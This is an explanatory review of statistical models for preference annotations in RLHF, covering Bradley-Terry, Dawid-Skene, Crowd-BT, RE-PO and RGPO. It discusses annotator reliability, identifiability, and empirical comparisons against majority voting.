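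A third possibility is that A really is better and ten people missed it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard reward modelling implicitly takes this view, treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. The gap then measures how easy it is to see that A is better, which can be very different from how much better it is. If B contains a dangerous drug dose and a third of annotators overlook it and choose B, the gap is 0.69. If B contains an obvious spelling mistake and only one annotator in 20 chooses B, the gap is 2.94. The reward model would learn to penalise the spelling mistake far more than the dose.

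One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but asking the same people again would help. If each person chooses A two-thirds of the time, independently on each occasion, their two answers will match 56% of the time, whereas people with fixed preferences will always give the same answer. But consistent answers don't show whether the minority has different tastes or is repeating a mistake. Because several explanations can be true at once, *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models each person as having their own preference and adds separate noise to each decision.

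The appropriate reading also depends on why the developer asked the annotators, although the Bradley-Terry loss is the same in every case. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes several roles. Annotators who stand in for the developer should predict the developer's judgement, so the developer can overrule them and treat their disagreements as noise. When annotators provide evidence about community standards, their disagreements are important information. Annotators with the authority to decide on behalf of the public need a fair voting rule, and there may be no correct answer for them to find.

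### What the model assumes about annotators

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the annotator, so a doctor's opinion of a medical answer counts as much as anyone else's. Extensions such as Crowd-BT, described in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), give each annotator a separate reliability.

The standard model also assumes the same amount of noise for every annotator and every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, relax this by dividing the gap by a noise level q that varies between prompts:

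P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B))/q)

A gap of 1 with q = 1 and a gap of 2 with q = 2 both give 73%, so choices determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise. The standard model sets q to 1 everywhere. If a vague prompt confuses annotators and their votes split almost evenly, the reward model learns that the responses are almost equally good. Khorasani and colleagues estimate q with a separate network, using annotators' ratings of how strong each preference is. They caution that the estimates may reflect errors in their models as well as the annotators' uncertainty.

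Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels assumes that the labels are independent once the scores are known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this assumption as "no annotator effects". But someone who dislikes bullet points may label hundreds of comparisons, and that dislike can affect all of them. Comparisons taken from a single ranking are also dependent. If three responses are equally good, three independent comparisons will form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) a quarter of the time, but one person's ranking of all three can't contain a cycle.

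Finally, annotators become more reliable as the gap between the scores widens. If one response really is better and the scores are correct, an annotator chooses it 55% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 95% at a gap of 3. In the one-coin model, an annotator is equally reliable on every item. GLAD uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry but replaces the gap with the annotator's ability multiplied by the item's easiness.

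Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring response is always at least 50%. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The model cannot represent this as a 70% error rate, so with enough such votes on the pair, it gives the wrong answer the higher score.

### Transitivity

Bradley-Terry places every response on a single scale, so its preferences are transitive. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A is more likely than not to beat C. The labels can still form a cycle by chance, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

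Real preferences can break this rule even when every individual is consistent. Suppose ten annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another ten rank them B, C, A and another ten rank them C, A, B. A then beats B 20–10, B beats C 20–10 and C beats A 20–10. Each response wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. The reward model would then predict a 50% split on every pair, although two-thirds of the annotators agree on each one. Raheja and Pochhi note that cycles also occur when annotators judge different pairs on different qualities, such as accuracy for one and tone for another.

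Bradley-Terry requires more than transitivity, because it also constrains how strong the preferences can be relative to each other. The odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. In the earlier example with a 15–15 tie, the votes contained no cycle but still did not fit the model.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's axiom concerns choices from longer lists. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B to stay the same whatever else is available. This property, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, leads to a formula for any number of options:

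P(choosing A) = e^(r(A)) ÷ (the sum of e^r over all the options)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With more, it can give the wrong probabilities when some options are near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet when half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" at 50% and split the other 50% between "cat" and "feline". But the formula keeps "dog" and "cat" equally likely, so it gives each of the three options a third.

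Xu and colleagues showed that this can reverse which answers a reward model scores higher. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give shorter answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Simulated annotators (GPT-4 with different instructions) chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model learned to score GPT-4's answers higher when each choice was between one answer from each model, but GPT-3.5's higher when each choice was between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

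The annotators' preferences had not changed, but the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. A model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives must therefore give the GPT-3.5 answer a higher score than any of the GPT-4 answers. Training on pairs avoids this problem, and so does splitting complete rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did.

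Voting theorists use the same name for a different condition, that the group's ranking of A and B shouldn't depend on a third option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that standard RLHF fails this condition even when people compare only two responses at a time. Suppose A beats both B and C by 16–14, while B beats C by 25–5. B has the most wins and gets the highest score, although A would rank first if C were absent. With enough comparisons of every pair, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count, a voting rule, does.

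### Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry compared

The two models differ in what they estimate and what they take for granted.

| | Dawid-Skene | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Latent truth | One correct label for each item | One score for each response, with only the gaps between scores having meaning |
| Competence | Estimated for each annotator; the same for all items with the same true label; requires an outside assumption that annotators are mostly right | Not estimated; the same for all annotators; rises with the score gap and never falls below 50% |
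| Independence | Labels are independent given the true labels and each annotator's error rates | Labels are independent given the scores, even when they all come from one annotator |
| What counts as noise | Any label that differs from the true one, including a sincere difference in taste | Any choice of the lower-scoring response, whether from wavering, different tastes or a mistake |
| Data needed | Annotator identities and overlapping labels, or a classifier that links similar items | The winner of each pair, plus either a network that generalises across responses or enough comparisons to connect them; no annotator identities |

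## How has annotator reliability been built into preference training?

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) combines Dawid-Skene's estimates of reliability with Bradley-Terry's scores in a model called Crowd-BT. The model was built to rank documents from comparisons by online workers, some of whom click at random or misunderstand the question. Several recent methods for training language models use the same formula.

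### Crowd-BT

Crowd-BT assumes that two things happen behind each label. The true preference favours A with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Annotator k then reports that preference correctly with probability ηₖ, and otherwise reports the opposite. Adding up the two ways to end with a vote for A gives

P(annotator k chooses A) = ηₖ σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(r(B) − r(A))

The σ terms come from Bradley-Terry, and ηₖ is annotator k's single accuracy from the one-coin model. If ηₖ is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. As in the one-coin model, labels from an annotator with ηₖ = 0.5 have no effect, and labels from one who is usually wrong count in reverse.

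Suppose the score gap gives A an 80% chance of winning. An annotator with ηₖ = 0.9 then chooses A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. This probability never passes 90%, however large the gap. The model can therefore treat a very surprising label as an annotator error, which limits how far the label can move the scores.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, σ(βₖ(r(A) − r(B))), where βₖ runs from −1 for an adversary to 1 for an ideal annotator. An annotator with a low positive βₖ struggles with close pairs but almost never gets an obvious one wrong. When the rewards differ by 10, an annotator with βₖ = 0.5 chooses the better response 99% of the time, whereas a Crowd-BT annotator with ηₖ = 0.8 errs on one pair in five. This formula suits annotators who judge quality poorly, while Crowd-BT suits those who sometimes click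 without reading.

Chen and colleagues fit Crowd-BT by alternately updating the scores and the annotators' reliabilities, starting from the assumption that every annotator is perfect. They tested this on 4,000 simulated labels from 100 annotators. When the annotators were right two-thirds of the time on average, plain Bradley-Terry ordered 80.0% of pairs correctly and Crowd-BT ordered 86.9% correctly. When they were right only a third of the time, Crowd-BT ordered 10.9% correctly, so its ranking was nearly the reverse of the true one. Setting each annotator's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers raised this to 89.7%.

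The gains on real data were smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two passages was harder to read, and compared the resulting ranking with the passages' official reading levels. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry did worst, at 66.9%.

Shejole and colleagues found a similar gain when they repeated the test on a slightly smaller version of this dataset. In their test on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, however, Crowd-BT barely improved on plain Bradley-Terry (79.17% against 79.01%), and their own method reached 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap, so there were probably few bad annotators left to discount. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers, plain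 Bradley-Terry lost much of its accuracy, while the methods that estimate reliability lost far less.

### RE-PO

*RE-PO* applies the Crowd-BT formula to language model training. Crowd-BT gives each object in a fixed list a score, whereas RE-PO gets the probability that one response beats another from the language model it is training. When the underlying method is DPO, this is the Bradley-Terry probability that DPO already calculates.

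Each recorded label has a hidden property, which is whether it matches the preference the annotator would have recorded without any error. Let p be the language model's current probability that the recorded winner is better, and η the annotator's current reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

In terms of odds, this multiplies the language model's odds by the annotator's odds. It is the vote-weighing rule from Dawid-Skene, with the language model as an additional voter. The training loss then treats w as a fractional label:

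Loss = −Σ [w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

Finally, each annotator's new reliability, η, is the average w of their labels. If an annotator gave four labels with w of 0.99, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.08, their new reliability would be 0.62. In practice, RE-PO processes the data in small batches and moves η only a tenth of the way towards the batch average after each batch.

The table shows the effect on a single label from an annotator with η = 0.9. The "pull" is how strongly the label pushes the two responses' scores apart in favour of the recorded winner. It is 1 − p in DPO and w − p in RE-DPO, the version of RE-PO built on DPO.

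| Model's probability for the recorded winner (p) | Probability that the label is correct (w) | Pull in DPO | Pull in RE-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The labels that most contradict the model have the most influence in DPO but almost none in RE-DPO. As long as η is above 50%, w is larger than p, so even the most doubtful label still moves the model slightly towards the recorded winner. *RE-PO* describes such labels as reversing the direction of training, but in this case its formulas only weaken their influence.

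The paper tests RE-DPO on MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. It evaluates the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares their answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. It rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with RE-DPO for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

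The largest gain, however, came from datasets that don't record who gave each label. *RE-PO* uses these for its main experiments and treats all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. With only one η, the method can't favour good annotators over bad ones, so differences in w come entirely from the language model's own predictions. The improvement therefore shows that discounting labels to which the model gives low probability can help, but it isn't evidence about the value of knowing who gave them. On MultiPref, *RE-PO* compares RE-DPO only with plain DPO. Running RE-DPO again with one shared η would have shown how much the 227 separate reliabilities contributed.

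The seven-point gain also depends on the starting reliability, which was 0.9. Starting from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave win rates of 30.9% to 31.4%, at most three points above DPO. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that makes every label slightly less certain, gave 29.7% without estimating anything. It beat RE-PO on length-controlled win rate in two of the eight combinations of training method and language model.

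*RE-PO* also proves that repeated updates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the language model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities already match the true preferences, and that these probabilities aren't all 50%. The true reliability is then the only value of η at which the average w equals η. However, a language model whose probabilities already matched the true preferences would not need the labels.

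An experiment tests whether the estimates remain accurate with an imperfect model. The paper treats GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, makes copies of a dataset to represent different annotators, and reverses some of the labels at random. The estimated reliabilities closely follow the true ones, both with one annotator and with two when only one gets noisier. An annotator who consistently favours confident answers would be a harder test, because the formula assumes that errors are random.

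### RGPO

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first fits Dawid-Skene to the votes, with "tie" as a third possible true label, and trains the language model only afterwards. It has four steps:

- Estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator and the most likely true label for each pair.
- Discard every pair whose most likely label is a tie.
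- Average the three correct-answer probabilities in each annotator's matrix to get one reliability score.
- Weight each remaining pair in the DPO loss by how strongly the annotators agreed, counting reliable annotators for more and leaving out those who voted for a tie.

Finally, RGPO calculates the entropy H of the weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. It then gives the pair a weight of ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1). If five equally reliable annotators split 3–2, H is 0.97 and the weight is 0.51. If they all agree, the weight is 0.88. A bare majority therefore has more than half the influence of a unanimous vote, and with the default settings no pair's weight can fall below 0.5.

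Discarding ties is a bigger change. When Huang and colleagues counted everyone's votes equally, 12% of MultiPref's pairs were ties, but Dawid-Skene classified 29% as ties. Suppose that when one response is better, annotators choose it 80% of the time, and choose a tie or the worse response 10% each. When the responses are equally good, they choose A or B 35% each and a tie 30%. If four annotators vote A, A, B and tie, counting votes makes A the winner, but if all three true labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a true tie is 64%. Scattered votes are more typical of tied pairs, so "tie" can become the label for pairs on which annotators disagree, even if few of them chose it.

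The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, without and with RGPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference model, and IPO (identity preference optimisation) is the fixed-gap method.

| Training data and model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 30.28 | 35.55 → 38.30 | 60.45 → 63.29 | 42.04 → 42.94 |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.12 | 50.82 → 51.95 | 73.09 → 80.05 | 54.56 → 55.82 |
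| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 30.28 | 28.78 → 31.82 | 28.62 → 40.32 | 38.72 → 38.78 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.12 | 44.34 → 46.42 | 31.01 → 38.46 | 47.56 → 48.19 |

All 12 win rates rose, and eight of the increases were statistically significant, although Huang and colleagues list only one random seed for training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that also uses a language model as judge, two of the 12 fell slightly. Training on HelpSteer2 made Qwen2.5-7B worse with every method, and RGPO only made the decline smaller.

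When DPO is used to train Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, most of the method's gain comes from Dawid-Skene. The full method adds 2.75 points to the length-controlled win rate, compared with 1.93 for Dawid-Skene without the agreement weights and 0.22 for the weights without Dawid-Skene.

The reliability scores need careful interpretation. MultiPref's annotators average 0.646, on a scale where random guessing among three answers would score 0.33. *RE-PO* scores most of the same 227 people close to 1, because it defines reliability differently and measures it against a language model. Huang and colleagues also found that most annotators with scores below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so their low scores may be due only to chance.

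HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so RGPO uses the position of each annotation in the list as a stand-in. It treats everyone who gave the first annotation on any pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Huang and colleagues defend this by showing that the positions differ systematically. The first three have higher average ratings, and the fourth and fifth have larger differences between the two responses. But HelpSteer2's creators asked for a fourth and fifth rating only when the first three differed widely. The later positions may therefore differ because they contain harder items rather than because different people filled them.

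### Can a model help judge the labels that train it?

RE-PO discounts labels to which the language model assigns a low probability, then trains the model on the reweighted labels. If the model starts with a mistaken preference, this can preserve it. Suppose an annotator is always right. The model gives the annotator's choices an 80% chance of being right on half the pairs, but only 20% on the other half, where the better answer is short and the model prefers long ones. Starting from 90%, the annotator's estimated reliability falls to 83% after one full update and 75% after two. If the model didn't change, the estimate would eventually reach 50%, and the labels would no longer count.

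In real training, the model also changes, and this annotator's labels move it in the right direction while they still have weight. The outcome depends on how fast the model and that weight change, and on what the other annotators choose. *RE-PO* acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust incorrect labels. To reduce this risk, the paper starts from models that already follow instructions well, and it reports that the estimates stayed stable across a wide range of settings.

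RE-PO can also be right to assign a label a low probability of being correct. In one task, the correct output was a single category number. The response labeled as better gave the right number and then added a long series of invented problems, several with wrong answers, while the other response gave the number and a two-sentence explanation. RE-PO assigned this label a 3.7% probability of being correct, and most readers would probably agree that the label was wrong.

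*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* analyses the same circularity in a method that trains simulated robots and gives each annotator a trust value, which can be negative. Annotators gain trust by agreeing with the current reward model. If the model were learning the reverse of the true preference, good annotators would lose trust and adversaries would gain it. To prevent this, training starts with zero reward everywhere and equal trust for everyone, so the majority sets the initial direction. In simulations with a reliable majority, this led to the right direction about 99% of the time. This approach doesn't help if most annotators share the same mistake.

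RGPO avoids this problem because it fits Dawid-Skene to the votes alone, before training, so the language model's preferences can't affect which annotators count as reliable. But an annotator who is right when most others are wrong can still lose influence.

Another approach is to measure annotators against something outside the model. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose showing chatbot users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Suppose experts check a few dozen pairs and find that the stronger model's answer is better 74% of the time. An attentive user should choose it at about that rate, and a user who clicks at random should choose it half the time. A user who chooses it 62% of the time is halfway between those rates, so their estimated attentiveness is 0.5.

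Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users, whose careful choices came from a reward model. They trained one model with DPO on all the labels and another on only the labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. With the 74% pairing, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 60% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, attentive and random users looked alike, and filtering left the win rate at 59%. A user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style will also appear inattentive.

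### Does discarding disputed pairs explain the gains?

RGPO discards many more pairs than its baseline. On MultiPref, it trains on 7,424 pairs, 19% fewer than the 9,177 left by ordinary vote counting. Huang and colleagues present shorter training times as a further advantage, but the time per epoch also fell by about 19%, as expected from the smaller dataset. RGPO's improvement over the baseline may come simply from leaving out disputed pairs, which would not require a model of the annotators.

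To test this, Huang and colleagues removed labels that annotators had marked as "not confident" or a "random guess" and trained with ordinary DPO on the rest. The length-controlled win rate rose from 35.55% to 36.08%, compared with 38.30% for RGPO. On Arena-Hard, confidence filtering reached 45.2%, about halfway between DPO's 43.7% and RGPO's 46.6%.

This comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that removing any doubtful labels is enough. But the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels, or 4%, and a label that its annotator doubts differs from a pair on which confident annotators disagree. A closer test would discard the 1,753 most disputed pairs and keep the ordinary majority label for the rest, so that both methods train on the same number of pairs.

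Another result in the paper is harder to reconcile with the objection. Huang and colleagues also tried using 1 − H itself as the weight, which gives a 3–2 pair about 3% of the influence of a unanimous one. This nearly discards disputed pairs, and it lowered the win rate to 35.54%, no better than plain DPO and worse than using no agreement weights (37.48%). They suggest that the smaller weights also weakened training overall, so the drop may not be due only to learning less from disputed pairs. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model should learn as little as possible from those pairs.

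On HelpSteer2, however, RGPO also improved the length-controlled win rate, even though it had no information about which person gave which label. *RE-PO* likewise had its largest gain with a single virtual annotator. In both cases, part of the benefit must come from how the methods treat doubtful labels, regardless of who gave them.

### Benchmarks with a language model as judge

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure whether a language model prefers the trained model's answers. This is a particular problem for RE-PO, which gives less weight to human labels that a language model finds implausible. If language models favor something people don't, such as a certain tone, discounting the people who disagree could raise the score while making the answers less like what people want. *RE-PO* repeats its MultiPref comparison with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and finds the same pattern. The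 gains therefore don't depend on one judge, but the two language models may still share preferences. Asking a new group of people to compare the answers would be a more direct test.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid language model judges by using classification tasks with expert or agreed answers. Their method assumes that an annotator gives the language model's predicted label distribution with weight β and guesses at random otherwise:

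P(label) = β × (model's probability for the label) + (1 − β)/K

K is the number of possible labels. With two labels, this is equivalent to Crowd-BT with η = (1 + β)/2. Cai and Li's attentiveness model has the same form. Since β can't be negative, η can't fall below 50%, so the method can give an annotator's labels no weight but can't reverse them.

On three datasets of real crowd labels, covering personal attacks, toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. The alternatives included applying majority voting or Dawid-Skene as a separate step before training. But Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers, which makes differences in reliability much larger than in an ordinary pool.

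They also developed a version that estimates each annotator's reliability separately for each task. This addresses a weakness that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies in models that use a single reliability score for each annotator in every context. Someone who is excellent at judging code may be a poor judge of medical advice. But separate estimates require more labels from each person, and many of the lowest-scoring annotators in MultiPref had given too few for even one reliable estimate.

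## Can competence be measured without an answer key?

Dawid-Skene estimates annotators' accuracy from how often they agree, without an answer key. But agreement alone can't distinguish a group that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

### The mirror image

Suppose that A is the better response in 60% of pairs, and that three one-coin annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. There are two ways for the first two to vote A and the third to vote B:

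- A is better, and only the third annotator is wrong: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.1296
- B is better, and only the third annotator is right: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0056

The total probability is 0.1352. Suppose instead that A is better in 40% of pairs and that the annotators are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The two products swap places, and the total is still 0.1352. The same happens for every other pattern of votes, so the two descriptions fit any dataset equally well, however large it is.

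Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this "label swapping". With K possible labels there are K! equivalent descriptions, so a dataset with three labels (first response better, second response better, tie) has six.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found such a pair of solutions for medical tests. They suggested keeping the one in which the standard test does better than chance, since otherwise nobody would use that test.

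Later methods make similar assumptions of varying strength. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, need only one designated annotator who is more likely to say "yes" when the true answer is yes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, assume that annotators beat chance on average, and reverse all the estimated accuracies if their average is below chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) keeps whichever version agrees better with the majority votes. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that people's labels are accurate and agree most of the time.

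A few known answers can replace the assumption, because they only have to show which of the two descriptions is right. An annotator's accuracy might be 80% under one description and 20% under the other. If the annotator then answers four out of five questions with known answers correctly, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of 80%. This works only if the five questions are typical of the rest.

### Working out accuracies from agreement rates

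For an annotator with accuracy p, let a = 2p − 1. This is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. When there are two labels, two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + a₁a₂)/2

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives a₁a₂. Suppose we know only how often three annotators, P, Q and R, agree:

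| Annotators | Agreement rate | Product of their a values |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 74% | 0.48 |
| P and R | 66% | 0.32 |
| Q and R | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of P's value, 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. So P's value is 0.8 or −0.8, which means an accuracy of 90% or 10%. These are the two mirror images. If we choose 90%, the first two rows give Q an accuracy of 80% and R an accuracy of 70%.

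Zhang and colleagues start EM from estimates of this kind. For each annotator, they use the two others whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance.

The calculation fails if R guesses. R then agrees with each of the others half the time, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. That leaves only the 74% agreement between P and Q, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. The calculation therefore needs at least three annotators who give informative answers.

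Annotators who are only slightly better than chance satisfy this condition but require much more data. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for the one-coin model gives a sufficient number of items, which grows as the inverse sixth power of the third most informative annotator's distance from chance. Halving that distance multiplies the number by 64. This is a worst-case guarantee, so real datasets may need far fewer items.

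Even with good annotators, small samples can make accuracy estimates unreliable. If Q and R share 100 items, their measured agreement will differ from the true 62% by at least five points about a third of the time. P's estimated accuracy falls to 84% if the measured agreement is 67%, and rises to an impossible 102% if it is 57%.

### When are the accuracies identifiable?

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, check whether this is plausible by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. With two labels and full confusion matrices, three annotators have seven unknowns: two error rates each, plus the share of items whose true label is the first of the two. Their votes form eight possible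 patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so seven of the frequencies are independent. Two annotators have five unknowns, but their votes provide only three independent frequencies.

Having more observed numbers than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Suppose four annotators must choose between two responses, but some pairs are really ties. A model that treats ties as a third hidden class has 14 unknowns, and the votes supply 15 independent frequencies. Yet Allman and colleagues report that infinitely many solutions fit equally well in this case. So if ties are a separate true label, a developer who has only four annotators and forces them to choose can't recover all their error rates.

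When annotators can give every label that might be true, three conditionally independent answers are generally enough to identify the model, apart from label swapping. Allman and colleagues show this using a theorem by J. Kruskal. The exceptions, such as when an annotator guesses, make up a vanishingly small share of the possible parameter values.

Two annotators can be enough if they label two groups of items with different shares of each true label. Hui and Walter applied this idea to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. They compared these miss rates with those among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, which were 3.0% and 3.3%.

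The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. In preference data, one group could be pairs where a stronger language model wrote the first response, and the other could be pairs where it wrote the second. An annotator who likes the weaker model's style would have different error rates in the two groups, violating the assumption. Lewis and Torgerson also warn that the method can perform very poorly when the groups have similar shares.

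All these results require conditional independence, which the data can't test with only three annotators because the three agreement rates exactly determine the three accuracies. If Q copied P's answers, the formula would give both a perfect score. Adding a fourth one-coin annotator gives six agreement rates for four accuracies, so a poor fit can reveal a problem but not its cause. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that identifiability is unclear for more elaborate models that add item difficulty and annotator ability, such as GLAD.

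Annotators also have to label some of the same items, though nobody has to label everything. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, prove that one well-trained annotator can make it possible to estimate the confusion matrix of everyone who shares enough items with that person. The developer usually doesn't know who the well-trained annotator is, so the paper suggests giving every pair of annotators some items in common.

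### Do preference datasets meet these conditions?

Nobody can calculate agreement rates from preference datasets with one label per pair, or tell whose answers agree without knowing who gave each label. Huang and colleagues say that very few public datasets have multiple labels for each item.

Even MultiPref, with four labels per comparison, has limited overlap between annotators. Its 227 annotators form 25,651 possible pairs, and the four who label each comparison form only six of them, so two annotators share an average of just 2.4 comparisons. Dawid-Skene doesn't need every two annotators to overlap, because it combines evidence from the whole network of annotators. But it must estimate six probabilities for each annotator, from an average of 184 labels each. HelpSteer3-Preference is much sparser. Even with five labels for each of its 40,476 comparisons, its more than 6,400 annotators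 would average fewer than 32 labels each.

Despite these averages, some people contributed very little, including most of the MultiPref annotators whom Huang and colleagues scored below 0.4 for reliability. A score based on so few labels is weak evidence of competence. Even when scored against an answer key, someone who is right 65% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting four or fewer out of ten right. A prior of the kind described earlier would limit the error, but RGPO's published formulas don't include one.

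RGPO's HelpSteer2 test uses annotation positions in place of individual people. Each position has far more labels, so its score should be more stable. But each position mixes labels from unknown people, so nobody can use the scores, which range from 0.479 to 0.699, to decide whom to retrain or trust.

Competence also varies by subject. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time about code and 55% of the time about medicine, and labels equal numbers of each. Their overall accuracy is 75%, so if we use that figure for every label, each vote multiplies the odds by 3. It should multiply them by 19 for code and by 1.2 for medicine.

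Fitting a separate model for each subject would fix this, but it would require more labels and, for each subject, the assumption that annotators are mostly right. That assumption may be reasonable for everyday advice but wrong for difficult medical questions.

### Does Dawid-Skene beat a majority vote?

It should do so when its assumptions hold and annotators differ enough. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) simulated 12 annotators labelling 1,500 items with two possible labels. Five annotators were right 85–97% of the time, five 58–72% and two only 35–50%. Each item received three, five or seven independent votes.

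Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without the two worst annotators. It grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, because a confusion matrix can correct for that kind of bias.

The simulation also had plenty of data on each annotator. Even at three votes per item, annotators gave an average of 375 labels each, about twice as many as in MultiPref.

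Tests on real labels give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on five crowdsourced datasets. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared the methods using nine language models as annotators on four tasks. Three involve judging how sentences relate to each other, and the fourth, RewardBench, involves choosing the better of two responses.

| Study | Task | Average votes per item | Majority vote accuracy | Dawid-Skene accuracy |
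|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Bird species | 39 | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether one text implies another | 10 | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Document quality | 4.6 | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dog breeds | 9.1 | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Kohli | MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 70.7% |
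| Kohli | SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Kohli | AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 89.5% |
| Kohli | RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Weighting votes with Dawid-Skene could help more with the crowd workers because their accuracy varied more. Paid online workers range from experts to people who click at random, whereas Kohli's nine models had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI. Under the one-coin model, the vote of the best of those nine should count only about 1.3 times as much as the vote of the worst, so a weighted vote will rarely differ from a simple majority. However, Kohli mainly blames the models' tendency to make the same mistakes on the same items.

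In Kohli's first three tasks, the correct answer to each item is the majority vote of 100 people, so a method that identified a well-founded minority view would lose points on those items.

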